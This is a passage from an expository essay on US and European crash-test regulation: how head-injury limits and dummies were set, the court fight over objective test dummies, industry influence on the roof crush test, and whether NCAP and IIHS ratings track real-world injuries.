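| Dummy | NHTSA's computer models | AAMA's method | Limit adopted in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year-old | 200–300 | 390 | 390 |
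| Three-year-old | 300–400 | 570 | 570 |
| Six-year-old | 500–600 | 723 | 700 |
| Small woman | 700 | 779 | 700 |
| Average man | 700 | 700 | 700 |

NHTSA called the results "approximately equivalent" and chose AAMA's method, partly because the association's members agreed on it. Yet the limits for the two youngest children are 30% and 43% above the top of the agency's own range. The models were also unreliable because they depended on guesses about how far a child's skull can bend before it breaks, and AAMA's method was stricter than the tendon method NHTSA first proposed. Even so, the choice of AAMA's method is the clearest sign of industry influence in the history of HIC. Because the scaling was so uncertain, NHTSA refused to set a higher limit for a six-year-old or a small woman than for an average man, but it did not apply the same caution to the infants.

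### What a passing score leaves open

The risk of injury at the limit is uncertain. Prasad and Mertz analyzed 54 head impacts on cadavers, in which one skull broke at a HIC of 450 and another stayed intact at 2,351. They estimated a 5% risk of skull fracture at a score of 700. A later analysis of the same impacts, which NHTSA used, estimated 31%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also cites 5% at a score of 700, but for severe head injury rather than skull fracture (IIHS).

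Concussion can occur at scores far below 700. Newman and colleagues estimated from 24 cases that a person has an even chance of concussion at a HIC of about 230. In NHTSA's compliance tests of cars from 1996 to 1999, the average score was 222 for drivers and 239 for passengers. The estimate implies that about half the occupants of a typical car that passed easily would have had a concussion, but it probably shouldn't be applied so literally, because 24 cases are very few and an air bag loads the head differently from a hard blow.

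One limit also covers adults of every age. *The Head AIS 4+ Injury Thresholds for the Elderly Vulnerable Road User* uses reconstructed accidents to estimate that older people outside cars face a 50% risk of severe head injury at a HIC of 1,082, about a quarter below the estimates in earlier studies. The Wayne State cadavers had landed on their foreheads, but James McElhaney of Duke University told the 2005 workshop that people and monkeys appear to tolerate only half as much in a blow to the side of the head as in one to the front.

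HIC uses only the head's acceleration in a straight line, and its most serious omission is rotation. When the head turns suddenly, the brain lags behind the skull, which stretches nerve fibres and the veins that drain the brain. In *Head Injury Criteria in Automotive Crash Testing*, Newman (1980) argued that no general relationship between head motion and injury inside the head could exist, and called the concept of HIC "invalid".

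By 2005 Newman also saw some merit in it. He told the workshop that straight-line and rotational acceleration are strongly correlated in experiments, so a car that lowers one will often lower the other. Andrew Mellor, of the motor sport federation FIA, had found much the same in 17 racing crashes. Another participant replied that this holds when the head strikes a surface squarely, but that a glancing blow can produce much more rotation than you would expect from the straight-line acceleration. A separate measure of rotation would therefore be most useful for glancing blows.

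The practical case for HIC is that testers could use it immediately and nobody had anything better. John Melvin, another participant, thought it was useful for cars, where testers do not know in advance what an occupant will hit or how hard. He thought it was unnecessary for helmets because the laboratory controls the blow, and most workshop participants agreed that helmet standards should leave it out. King thought HIC was deficient, but wrote in 2000 that neither the government nor researchers had accepted a substitute.

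Cars also did much better on the test over time. In 1986 almost half of the tests that NHTSA reviewed had failed. In 124 tests of cars from 1997 to 1999, 94% of drivers and 92% of passengers scored 700 or less. HIC was not the only reason, since air bags and wider use of seat belts would have protected heads under almost any measure. Thomas Gennarelli, a neurosurgeon at the Medical College of Wisconsin, reported that as car interiors became softer, people suffered fewer local brain injuries and more diffuse ones, which spread through the brain's nerve fibres. Some of that change may have come from doctors becoming better at recognising mild injuries, but it still suggests that cars improved most against the kind of injury that HIC measures best.

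NHTSA's own researchers tried to fill the gap in 2013, when Erik Takhounts and colleagues published the Brain Injury Criterion (BrIC). BrIC takes the head's peak speed of rotation around each of three axes, divides each speed by a critical value taken from computer models of how far brain tissue stretches, and combines the three results. NHTSA proposed in 2015 to include BrIC in its star ratings, but critics objected that it predicted many more brain injuries than real crashes produce. In November 2024 the agency settled its next revision of the ratings, which added tests of driver-assistance technology and left BrIC out.

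Later research partly supports the critics. *Development of a repetitive traumatic brain injury risk function* drew on real collisions with pedestrians and found that existing risk curves for BrIC may predict too many injuries. The stretching of brain tissue, calculated with a computer model, distinguished mild from severe injuries better than measures of head motion did. This calculation is harder to write into a rule because regulators and carmakers would first have to agree on a model of the brain.

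### Whose body the dummy represents

In the 1970s, GM developed the Hybrid III, the main dummy used in modern frontal crash tests. It represents a man of average size. Its head is a padded aluminium shell, and engineers adjusted the stiffness of the vinyl skin so that the head responds to hitting a hard surface much as a cadaver's does. The shell cannot crack, so engineers have to estimate the risk of fracture from the formula.

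The Hybrid III dummy entered regulation because GM petitioned for it. Carmakers could choose between it and its predecessor from 1986, and in November 1993 NHTSA made it compulsory. The agency considered it the most humanlike dummy available, with a better neck and chest than its predecessor and almost four times as many measurements. NHTSA also had practical reasons to accept a dummy that a carmaker had already developed in detail, especially after a court had faulted the agency's earlier dummy specification. GM's petition probably brought a better dummy into the rules sooner, but it also kept the average man as the standard occupant.

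Air bags exposed the weakness of that choice because they inflate with great force, and NHTSA concluded that very small women were probably the largest group of drivers who could not sit at a safe distance, even with a seat belt on. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), the NHTSA rule that introduced the new HIC limit, therefore required air bags that posed less risk to small women and young children, and added new dummies to test them. One was a small female Hybrid III, roughly 1.5 metres tall and 50 kilograms. Only about one woman in twenty is smaller, so this dummy represents the women in most danger from an air bag but not the average woman.

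Kleinberger and colleagues wrote that no data were available to compare the strength of female and male tissue, so NHTSA obtained most of the small woman's limits by scaling the man's. This lowered the limit on thigh-bone force from 10 to 6.8 kilonewtons and the limit on chest compression from 63 to 52 millimetres. For chest acceleration, scaling by size would have given women a higher limit than men, but NHTSA assumed that women's less dense bones would cancel out this advantage and kept both limits at 60 g.

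The head measure has a somewhat better basis, because the skull data behind HIC came from both sexes. In 17 frontal tests of 1998 and 1999 cars at 48 kilometres an hour, Transport Canada recorded low average HIC scores for the small female dummy, 205 as driver and 206 as passenger. If women are at greater risk in frontal crashes, HIC is unlikely to show it.

Studies of real crashes do find a greater risk for women, but they disagree about its size. *Automobile injury trends in the contemporary fleet* (Forman et al., 2019) found that belted women had 73% higher odds of serious injury in frontal crashes than belted men, after adjusting for age, body size, crash severity and other factors. *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males* (Brumbelow and Jermakian, 2022) attributed much of the usual gap to differences in cars and crashes. Women tend to drive smaller, lighter cars,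 while men are more likely to drive pickups. In similar frontal crashes, most of the gap in serious injuries disappeared, but women were still about twice as likely to suffer a moderate injury.

The gap in death risk between women and men has narrowed. NHTSA estimated in 2022 that, in physically similar crashes, women's risk of death was about 18% higher than men's in cars from model years before 2010, and about 6% higher in model years 2010 to 2020. This fits the view that modern belts and air bags have helped women more than men, but it does not show that the small female dummy was the reason. Better dummies would not remove the part of the gap that comes from women driving lighter cars. A stronger argument for better dummies is that women still suffer more moderate injuries than men in similar crashes.

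NHTSA's newer female dummy, the THOR-05F, is meant to fix some of these shortcomings. Like the small Hybrid III, it is the size of a small woman, but its designers based its shape and responses more closely on female bodies and gave it many more sensors. In November 2025 the US Department of Transportation presented the finished design and released the technical documents that manufacturers need to build it. The department still had to complete a rule before it could use the dummy in official tests. Some carmakers argued that the THOR-05F might exaggerate the risk of injury. To settle that dispute, researchers would have to compare the dummy's readings with women's injuries in matching crashes. NHTSA lacked the same kind of evidence when it set the first limits for women.

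## Repeatable tests and realistic tests

The dispute over the THOR-05F is about representativeness, or how well a test covers the people and conditions of real use. A test also needs repeatability, and it can have either quality without the other.

Suppose that in real rollovers the roof of car A caves in by 100 millimetres on average, and the roof of car B by 200. One laboratory presses a plate gently onto the middle of each roof and records 20 millimetres for both cars every time. This test is perfectly repeatable, but it cannot tell the cars apart however often it is run. Another laboratory rolls the cars down a bank, which is closer to a real crash. Car A's roof caves in by 40, 90 and 170 millimetres in three runs, and car B's by 120, 200 and 280. A single run of each car could easily put them in the wrong order. More runs would fix that but would wreck more cars.

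### The dummy in court

Under a 1966 law, every US vehicle safety standard must be practicable, meet the need for safety and be "stated in objective terms". Carmakers used the last condition to challenge NHTSA's revised Standard 208. The revision required passive protection, which works without any action by the occupants and in practice meant air bags. A car complied if the readings from dummies stayed within set limits in several crashes, including one into a fixed barrier at 30 miles an hour. NHTSA used the dummy specified in the Society of Automotive Engineers' (SAE) Recommended Practice J963. The agency admitted that J963 might not give "totally reproducible results", but considered it the most complete specification available.

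Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers challenged the standard in a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, which ruled in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). General Motors, which was developing its own air bag, did not join them. The carmakers argued that air bags were not ready, and the judges replied that Congress had meant NHTSA to push firms into developing new technology. The carmakers also argued that seat belts protected people better, but only 1% to 5% of occupants wore a combined lap and shoulder belt, and the judges left the choice between belts and air bags to the agency.

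The carmakers won on objectivity by two votes to one. The majority held that a test is objective if it can give identical results under identical conditions, a rational procedure can demonstrate the result, and compliance depends on instrument readings rather than opinion. J963 fell short in at least three places. It allowed the dummy's neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces on the head. Two dummies could both satisfy its chest requirements and still record very different decelerations. It also did not specify the thickness of the padding over the head, where one of the sensors sat.

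The SAE had not offered J963 for this purpose. In May 1971 the SAE's dummy subcommittee noted that the document described a research tool in general terms and "can only be used as a guide". Here the industry's engineers were more candid about their specification's limits than the regulator that made it law.

NHTSA had assured the carmakers that it would not hold a failed agency test against a firm if the firm's own properly conducted tests showed compliance and the results differed only because of differences between dummies. The majority called this assurance "illusory", because NHTSA's staff would still have to judge what had caused the difference.

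The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, sided with NHTSA and warned that striking down the standard over its test would allow "the tail to wag the dog". The majority replied that the injury limits and test procedures were the dog, and the tail was whatever hardware a manufacturer chose to meet them. In their view, without an adequate test NHTSA would simply be ordering firms to install air bags. The majority had also taken their definition of "objective" from the group's own earlier comments, in which it had complained that no two carmakers were likely to test with identical dummies.

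The carmakers also objected that NHTSA kept changing the rule, which by then had run to 24 notices. The court rejected this objection, finding that almost all the changes had followed the carmakers' own comments and petitions and had generally relaxed the requirements or allowed more time. For instance, the first deadline for passive protection had slipped from January 1972 to August 1973. This is unusually good evidence of industry influence through comments, because the court examined the record and ruled for the firms on another point in the same opinion.

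Judge William Miller dissented on the dummy. He read the law as requiring the safety standard to be objective, but not the methods of testing compliance with it. He took "objective" to mean measurable, so a limit of 60 g on chest deceleration already qualified. He argued that if NHTSA could order carmakers to develop air bags, it could also expect them to help refine the dummy, and that it owed them a full specification only a reasonable time before the standard took effect. He thought the majority had the order backwards and would indefinitely postpone a device that promised to save lives.

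Miller had a point about incentives, since firms that oppose a rule have little reason to help build a good test device if the agency cannot act until one exists. The deadline for complete passive protection was also still more than two and a half years away. But his distinction between the limit and the test is hard to defend, because a 60 g limit does not set a fixed level of protection when the dummy's chest is loosely specified.

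The carmakers had also argued that the dummy predicted human injury poorly. The majority had already rejected the dummy because its results were not repeatable, so it saw no need to decide whether the dummy was realistic.

### From J963 to Part 572

The court told NHTSA to write specifications that would give comparable results in different laboratories, and to delay passive restraints until a reasonable time afterwards. At the request of Ford and other carmakers, NHTSA had already added another option for cars built from August 1973, seat belts with an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. In *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1973), the Sixth Circuit said its earlier ruling had indefinitely postponed every option except this one. It also held that, without a valid dummy, the front belts had to meet only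 an older standard for belts as components, which covers properties such as breaking strength and whether the colour runs. A more repeatable test of the webbing thus replaced a crash test that measured loads on the occupant.

In 1973, NHTSA published a much more detailed dummy specification in a new section of the federal regulations, Part 572. The first dummy listed there was the Hybrid II, which represented a man of average size. The agency did this within about a year of the ruling, so the court's demand seems to have been reasonable, and the defects of J963 can explain little of any delay to air bags after 1973.

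*The Process of Evalution and Documentation of Crash Test Dummies*, by Rhule, Rhule and Donnelly of NHTSA, describes the checks that a new dummy must now pass. Engineers take several dummies apart, from more than one manufacturer if possible, and compare every part with drawings that are free of patent claims and open for anyone to use. They then drop the head, bend the neck and strike the chest and knees under fixed conditions. Laboratories typically repeat these small tests before and after each official crash test to confirm that the dummy still responds correctly. To check that a new dummy is durable, engineers also put it through harder blows, sled tests and full crashes.

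NHTSA measures repeatability by dividing the standard deviation of the readings by their mean. It rates a variation of up to 5% as excellent, up to 8% as good, up to 10% as marginal, and anything higher as unacceptable. The agency calculates this for one dummy and then across several, and the results can differ considerably. When engineers dropped the heads of two ES-2re side-impact dummies, the readings varied by 1.1% for one and 1.6% for the other, but by 5.4% when they pooled the two.

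Very low variation can also be a warning sign. Rhule and colleagues give the example of a dummy whose ribs can move only 50 millimetres before they hit a stop. If every blow is hard enough to reach the stop, the dummy records 50 millimetres each time and looks perfectly repeatable, even if the ribs would have moved by different amounts without the stop.

A dummy's likeness to a human body has weaker legal standing. According to Rhule and colleagues, it is important when NHTSA chooses a dummy but "not a requirement in Part 572". Until shortly before they wrote, the agency's staff had judged it by eye, comparing the dummy's responses with those of cadavers. An ISO method existed, but it weighted the parts of the body using a poll of ISO members, and NHTSA's researchers replaced it with their own calculation. Routine checks can still miss ways in which a dummy behaves unlike a human body. A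 plate in the back of the ES-2, an earlier version of the same side-impact dummy, carried load in a way that no human back would, and engineers noticed this only after extensive crash tests in several vehicles.

### The roof test of 1971

In a rollover, a car's roof may cave in on the people beneath it. NHTSA's Standard 216, issued in December 1971 and in force from September 1973, tests roof strength by slowly pressing a steel plate onto the roof of a stationary car. In the original version, the force rose to 1.5 times the car's unloaded weight or 5,000 pounds, whichever was less, and the car passed if the plate moved no more than 5 inches.

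*Industry Concealment of Tests Undermined Development of Meaningful Rollover Crash Roof Crush*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, is based partly on internal GM documents. It describes a tougher proposal from January 1971. GM and the carmakers' trade association asked for changes that April, and NHTSA adopted nearly all of them.

| Part of the procedure | Proposal, according to Public Citizen | Final rule | Industry's reason for the change |
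|---|---|---|---|
| Size of plate | 12 by 12 inches | 30 by 72 inches | A "more realistic loading condition" |
| Forward tilt | 10 degrees | 5 degrees | None quoted |
| Sides tested | Both front corners, one after the other | One | Most rollovers damage one side, roofs are symmetrical, and a second result may not be repeatable |
| Glass | No instruction quoted | In place, with windows closed | Control of test variables |

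A small, steeply tilted plate concentrates the force on the pillar beside the windscreen, while a large plate spreads it. GM had tested six of its own models by the proposed method, and its report of March 1971 recorded that five had failed. According to Public Citizen, GM's comments on the proposal a month later did not mention these results. Disclosing the results might not have weakened GM's technical arguments, but NHTSA would have known how much the company stood to gain from the changes.

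A 1994 notice in the Federal Register partly conflicts with this account. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Roof Crush Resistance*, NHTSA described the large plate and the 5-degree tilt and wrote that it had "initially proposed" these requirements in January 1971. If so, GM did not obtain them by commenting in April. However, that sentence is brief background in a notice about two later petitions, and it may refer only loosely to the standard as a whole. Public Citizen cites the comments page by page and notes that GM had crossed out an instruction to repeat the test on the other front corner, which it could hardly have done unless NHTSA had proposed that instruction. The abstract of *An Evaluation of Production Vehicle Roof Strength* also describes a proposal with a smaller plate, a steeper angle and both sides tested in turn. Public Citizen's version is therefore more likely to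 be right, though only the text of the January notice can confirm it.

NHTSA wrote in 1994 that it had patterned its roof strength test on an SAE standard, J374, and Friedman and Nash's *Advanced Roof Design for Rollover Protection* says that GM had originally proposed the SAE practice behind the test. It is unclear whether NHTSA first tried something stricter, but either way the method came from the industry's own engineers.

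Public Citizen is much less reliable on the harm. It says roof crush killed about 7,000 people a year, when all rollovers killed roughly 10,000. The figure probably comes from a 2001 notice in which NHTSA estimated that 6,934 people a year suffered serious or fatal injuries in rollovers where the roof caved in and injured them. Most of them must have survived. By 2009 NHTSA put the deaths that a stronger roof might prevent at 667 a year, though it deliberately left out people who were not wearing seat belts or were thrown from the car.

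The weakened test still did some good. In the early 1970s many cars were hardtops, with no pillar between the front and rear side windows. Kahane (1989), in *An Evaluation of Door Locks and Roof Crush Resistance of Passenger Cars*, estimated for NHTSA that the shift to cars with pillars saved 110 lives a year. He credited Standard 216 with the shift but said other causes may have contributed.

### Whom repeatability favours

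Critics of the carmakers see the demand for repeatability as a way to get easier tests. They argue partly that a firm can show within weeks that two dummies give different readings, while showing that a test misses the crashes that hurt people takes years of accident records. In *Chrysler*, the judges examined the dummy's neck and chest in detail, yet deferred to NHTSA on whether the standard met the need for safety. A carmaker with evidence of inconsistent readings therefore also has a better chance in court than a safety group with evidence that the test is unrealistic.

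The reply is that an unrepeatable test is unfair and unenforceable. Suppose the maximum allowed head score is 1,000 and results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10%. A car that averages 950 will fail about three tests in ten, and its maker could face a fine because of the neck on a particular dummy. But noise also helps bad cars pass. A car that averages 1,050 will pass about a third of the time, and a firm that can run three tests and report the best will get a pass about two times in three. If the standard deviation falls to 3%, the same car passes a single test only about 6% of the time. NHTSA's 1971 assurance to the carmakers would have given weight to such lucky results, so buyers also had reason to want a better dummy.

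The reply is convincing about the dummy in *Chrysler*, but it covers only part of what the industry asked for in the roof test. Repeatability justifies a more lenient procedure only if a stricter one would have been less repeatable. It doesn't justify the rule on glass. Fixing the condition of the glass does make results more consistent, but as Public Citizen points out, NHTSA could have made them just as consistent by removing the glass from every car. The choice mattered. Friedman and Nash report that a bonded windscreen can supply more than 30% of a roof's strength in the test, but almost always breaks or comes loose when the roof first hits the ground. Repeatability doesn't justify the size and tilt of the plate either, since a small plate at 10 degrees is no harder to position than a large one at 5.

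The objection to testing both sides was more serious. The first push bends the metal, perhaps a little differently in each car, so the second push may not start from the same shape each time. But according to Public Citizen, people sitting under the side that hits the ground second are most often killed or badly hurt. Leaving out the second push therefore gave up a good deal of realism for consistency.

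Fully realistic tests have problems too. NHTSA tried throwing cars with dummies inside from a raised cart, but reported in 2001 that the crashes were too severe to separate good roofs from bad ones and that the dummies' movements were "inherently unrepeatable". Dropping cars upside down produced more lifelike damage than the plate did, but less consistently. When NHTSA pressed the plate much further into the roof, by 10 or 15 inches, the results correlated strongly, at 0.94, with those of the drop tests. This suggests that a slow test can substitute for a fast one, but not that either predicts injuries. In the same notice, the agency conceded that cars with good results in the roof test did not appear to protect people better in severe real crashes.

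Researchers even disagreed about whether roof strength mattered. GM's engineers rolled cars with ordinary and reinforced roofs and concluded that a stronger roof did not reduce injuries, because the head is hurt as it dives into the roof at the moment of contact. Friedman and Nash studied film of the same tests and concluded that the collapsing roof drove the head down into the neck. NHTSA later found some support for Friedman and Nash's view in accident data, which showed a statistically significant link between how far the roof had caved in and injuries to people wearing belts.

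Congress ordered an upgrade in 2005, and NHTSA completed it in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Roof Crush Resistance; Phase-In Reporting Requirements* (2009). The rule doubled the force that the roofs of lighter vehicles must withstand to three times the vehicle's weight, and set the requirement at 1.5 times for heavier vehicles that the old rule had exempted. The roof must also leave a minimum amount of headroom. Carmakers had complained that measuring headroom with a dummy would make results less repeatable, so NHTSA substituted a fixed head-shaped device, which kept the requirement and resolved much of the objection.

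The largest carmakers' association repeated its 1971 argument that testing both sides would make results less consistent, but this time NHTSA required tests of both sides. With a few exceptions, the lighter vehicles had to comply by September 2015, almost 44 years after the original rule. The agency expected the upgrade to prevent 135 deaths a year and cost buyers $69 to $114 per affected vehicle.

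Consumer groups had asked for a moving rollover test, which could have checked the belts, doors and roof together. NHTSA kept the slow plate, which was defensible given its experience with the cart. Its delay in testing the second side of the roof is harder to excuse, because the eventual solution was simply to press the plate on one side and then the other, much as the agency had apparently proposed in 1971.

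## Crash ratings made outside the industry's committees

Carmakers had good reason to fight over the details of the roof test, because a car that failed it could not be sold. An independent rating can't keep a car off the market, so the rating body can use a harsher crash test than the law requires and rely on buyers to avoid the worst cars.

In *Designing to the Test*, a history of American car regulation after 1966, Vinsel analyses performance standards in three parts: how agencies construct them, how agencies enforce them, and whether firms build them into their design procedures and routines. Nobody enforces a crash rating, so whether it makes cars safer depends entirely on the third part. Designing to the test also happens at this stage, when a firm improves its product under the tested conditions but improves it less, or not at all, under others. The improvement can still save many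 people whose crashes resemble the test.

### The American programme

A 1972 law called for comparative safety information for car buyers. NHTSA set up the publicly funded New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) in 1978 and began crashing cars the next year. Each car hit a rigid wall head-on at 35 miles an hour, rather than the 30 in Standard 208. Energy rises with the square of speed, so the faster crash involves 36% more of it. NCAP also filled a gap in the law, because the long fight over air bags meant that carmakers did not have to certify ordinary cars in a crash test with dummies until the 1987 model year.

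NHTSA chose a test speed of 35 miles an hour after crashing Chevrolet Citations, which it considered among the safest new cars, at 35, 40 and 48 miles an hour. The driver dummy's head injury criterion (HIC) scores were 845, 1,039 and 4,167, against a limit of 1,000, so at least one car on sale could pass at 35. But only four of the first 13 models tested kept both front dummies within the legal injury limits.

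In these early tests NHTSA also put a dummy of a six-year-old in the back seat with only a lap belt. The dummy folded forward over the belt, and its head struck the front seat, the floor or its own legs. In the 12 tests with usable readings, its average HIC over 15 ms was 1,943, nearly three times the limit of 700 that NHTSA later adopted for a child of that age. Researchers who reviewed the records decades later found no sign that NHTSA had published these results. The public could request the films, but few parents would have known to ask. The agency stayed silent about the results even in 1986, when federal accident investigators recommended shoulder belts for back seats, and NCAP did not test a back-seat dummy again for nearly 25 years. No evidence connects the omission to carmakers, so NHTSA appears to have left important results unpublished even though it was independent of them.

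At first NHTSA published the front dummies' raw readings, which critics said confused buyers. After a Senate committee asked for something clearer, the agency introduced a scale of one to five stars in December 1993. It converted HIC and chest acceleration, in g, into probabilities of serious injury:

head risk = 1 / [1 + e^(5.02 − 0.00351 × HIC)]

chest risk = 1 / [1 + e^(5.55 − 0.0693 × chest acceleration)]

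combined risk = head risk + chest risk − (head risk × chest risk)

A combined risk of up to 10% earned five stars, up to 20% four, up to 35% three and up to 45% two. GAO's *Highway Safety* (1995), a review by Congress's auditors, shows that a small difference in test results could change a car's rating. With a chest reading of 40 g, a car with a HIC of 550 got five stars and a car with 555 got four.

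When NHTSA crashed a batch of nearly identical Chevrolet Citations at three laboratories, the driver's head injury criterion, measured over 15 ms, varied by 26% of its average. GAO compared NHTSA's results for 119 models with the carmakers' own tests, which essentially duplicated the crash in NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program. The two tests gave the driver the same number of stars in 55% of cases and the passenger the same number in 45%. A one-star difference between two cars therefore told a buyer very little.

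Carmakers kept some influence over how the ratings were measured. The head-injury formula came from the injury curve that Prasad of Ford and Mertz of GM had published in 1985, and manufacturers could choose which of two dummies NHTSA put in their cars. But NHTSA chose the test speed and the thresholds for the stars, and it published the scores. Although the programme could not punish them, manufacturers repeatedly told GAO that they had to design cars for its test as if it were the standard, and a NHTSA official called it "a de facto standard".

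### Europe, and crashes with part of the front

A full-width crash spreads the load across the whole front of the car. It tests belts and air bags severely, because the car stops abruptly, but it is easier on the structure around the occupants. In an offset crash, part of the front absorbs most of the energy, and the engine and wheels are more likely to push into the cabin.

Euro NCAP, which European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups support, published its first results, from an offset crash test, in February 1997. Carmakers objected that the criteria were too severe for any car to earn four stars for occupant protection. The Volvo S40 earned four stars that July. A firm can hardly design a new car body in five months, so the carmakers' objection was probably wrong when they made it.

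In 1995, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by US insurers, began rating cars in a "moderate overlap" crash test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. Carmakers adapted their cars until almost every model earned the top grade, "good", and the test no longer distinguished between them. But people still died in frontal crashes. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of good-rated cars involved only a front corner.

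In 2012 IIHS therefore added a "small overlap" test, in which a car travelling at 40 miles an hour hits a rigid barrier with 25% of its width. The barrier often misses the frame rails, the long metal beams that absorb energy in other frontal crashes, so the cabin has to take most of the force. Engineers grade the car on how far the structure intrudes into the cabin, on the crash dummy's sensor readings and on how well the belts and air bags control the dummy's movement. At first about 10% of models earned a good rating and 40% a poor one.

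Thirteen carmakers soon redesigned models for the new test. In *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance*, Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues (2014) identified three approaches: reinforcing the cabin, making the fenders absorb energy, and adding parts that catch the barrier and push the car sideways off it. They found that, of 36 models tested after changes, half of those with the least intrusion combined all three approaches, and that the changes added only modest weight. These physical improvements would help in many crashes with a tree or pole, at least on the side where the carmakers made them.

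### The side that IIHS did not test

IIHS ran the small overlap test only on the driver's side, since every car has a driver and many have no passenger. *Small overlap gap* (IIHS, 2016) reports the results of passenger-side tests on seven small SUVs, all of which had good ratings on the driver's side.

| Model | Did both sides look alike? | Passenger-side rating | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
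| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Yes | Good | Structure did slightly worse than on the driver's side |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Yes | Acceptable | Structure did equally well, but a dummy's head slid between the air bags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Yes | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Yes | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Yes | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
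| 2014 Nissan Rogue | No | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion; the door's hinge pillar tore off |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | No | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion; the door opened |

Engineers removed the bumper covers to compare the two sides, and only the Rogue and the RAV4 looked different from one side to the other. The Forester and the CX-5 probably had thicker or stronger metal on the driver's side, which would not have been visible from outside. In *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses in driver- and passenger-side IIHS tests*, Mueller and Nolan (2016) attribute the lower ratings mainly to greater intrusion.

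Seven SUVs are a small sample, and IIHS crashed each only once in this way. The institute thought the differences in the Tucson and the CR-V might be normal variation between tests. Some asymmetry is also unavoidable, because the mountings for the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's side, but neither explanation can account for differences of 10 or 13 inches.

A second comparison makes designing to the test the most likely explanation. IIHS also ran the older moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well enough for a good rating. Carmakers sell many of these models worldwide, and testers in countries that drive on the left run that test on the right side of the car. Only IIHS had run the small overlap test, and only on the left side. The RAV4 protected its passenger poorly when IIHS ran it on the right.

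Carmakers were only partly to blame for improving the driver's side first. David Zuby, chief research officer at IIHS, said the institute had encouraged them to start there if that meant improving more cars quickly. Several had strengthened models already in production instead of waiting for the next generation. The tests show that passengers missed out on an improvement, not that they were worse off than before 2012. In 2014, more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States.

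IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017. None of the midsize cars in the first group had a poor or marginal structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017), so some manufacturers had evidently strengthened both sides before the passenger's side was graded. The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018) reported that Ford reinforced only the driver's side of the Escape for the 2017 model year, and the car earned a poor passenger-side rating. In the same month, five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings, according to FenderBender (2018). IIHS closed the gap between the two sides within a few years only because it had looked for one, and by 2023 virtually every car it tested was good on both sides.

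### Do better ratings mean fewer injuries?

GAO compared NCAP results for cars from model years 1982 to 1991 with deaths among drivers who wore seat belts or had air bags. It counted 1,036 deaths in frontal crashes among about 19 million registered cars and divided the models into fifths by their test results.

| Models, by NCAP result | Average risk of serious injury in the test | Driver death rate, compared with the best fifth |
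|---|---|---|
| Best fifth | 9% | – |
| Second | 14% | 15% higher |
| Third | 19% | 14% higher |
| Fourth | 31% | 1% lower |
| Worst fifth | 72% | 28% higher |

Only the worst fifth of cars differed from the others by more than chance could easily explain. A driver's risk in the test was about eight times as high in the worst cars as in the best, but the death rate was only 28% higher. The death rates differed less partly because few real crashes match the test, and partly because deaths per registered car also depend on who drives it, how far and how fast. GAO adjusted for model year and body style, but not for the driver's age or record. It also analyzed accident data that included the severity of each crash, but only 46 single-car and 131 two-car cases were usable, and the results were inconclusive.

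NHTSA's statistician Charles Kahane had avoided part of this problem in 1994 by studying head-on collisions between two cars whose drivers both wore belts. Because both drivers were in the same crash, how often each kind of car crashed mattered less. Drivers of cars with good NCAP scores were 15% to 25% less likely to die. NHTSA itself called the correlation "far from perfect", and other researchers found no correlation. A 1983 comparison found 207 driver deaths per million cars a year in models that met the HIC limit in NCAP, and 217 in models that exceeded it.

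Critics argue that the American test, NCAP, brought its main benefits early and that carmakers have since only tuned belts and air bags to earn better star ratings. They point to 31 NCAP tests of small and midsize cars over four decades. The driver dummy's score on the head injury criterion (HIC) fell by 40% between models from around 1980 and around 1990. By 2020 it was 76% below the 1980 level, but with only about five cars per decade, the fall after 1990 was not statistically significant. In frontal crashes on the road, 1.66% of belted drivers were seriously injured in cars from before 1990, compared with 1.39% in cars from 2010 onwards.

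The critics' explanation is that a car built for a violent crash may be too stiff for a mild one. A stiff front keeps the engine out of the cabin at high speed, but at lower speeds it stops the occupants more sharply than necessary. The NCAP crash changes a car's speed by about 39 miles an hour, including the rebound. Only 0.33% of belted people in frontal crashes experience a change of 35 to 40 miles an hour, and they account for 8.6% of the severe injuries. About half of all severe injuries happen when the change is below 26 miles an hour.

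The critics' own figures show a large gain where the test applies. In crashes with a speed change of 35 to 40 miles an hour, the risk of severe injury fell from 14.1% in data for 1988 to 1991 to 7.3% in data for 1994 to 2015. At 20 to 30 miles an hour, however, it rose to about two and a half times its earlier level, and the critics calculate that the two changes almost cancelled out. That calculation is fragile because they had no early figures for crashes below 20 miles an hour and assumed the same increase there. The overall injury rates are also too imprecise to settle the matter, since their margins of error allow anything from a fall of about three-quarters to a rise of about 40%. The critics are right that nobody has demonstrated a large overall benefit from the later tuning, but they haven't shown that there was no benefit.

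The evidence for the small overlap test is more recent and favourable. In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, Teoh and Monfort (2023) calculated the rate of driver deaths among drivers in police-recorded frontal crashes. They adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles involved. Compared with drivers of vehicles rated poor, drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die, and those in vehicles rated acceptable were 11% less likely. The difference for vehicles rated marginal was 5%, which was not statistically significant.

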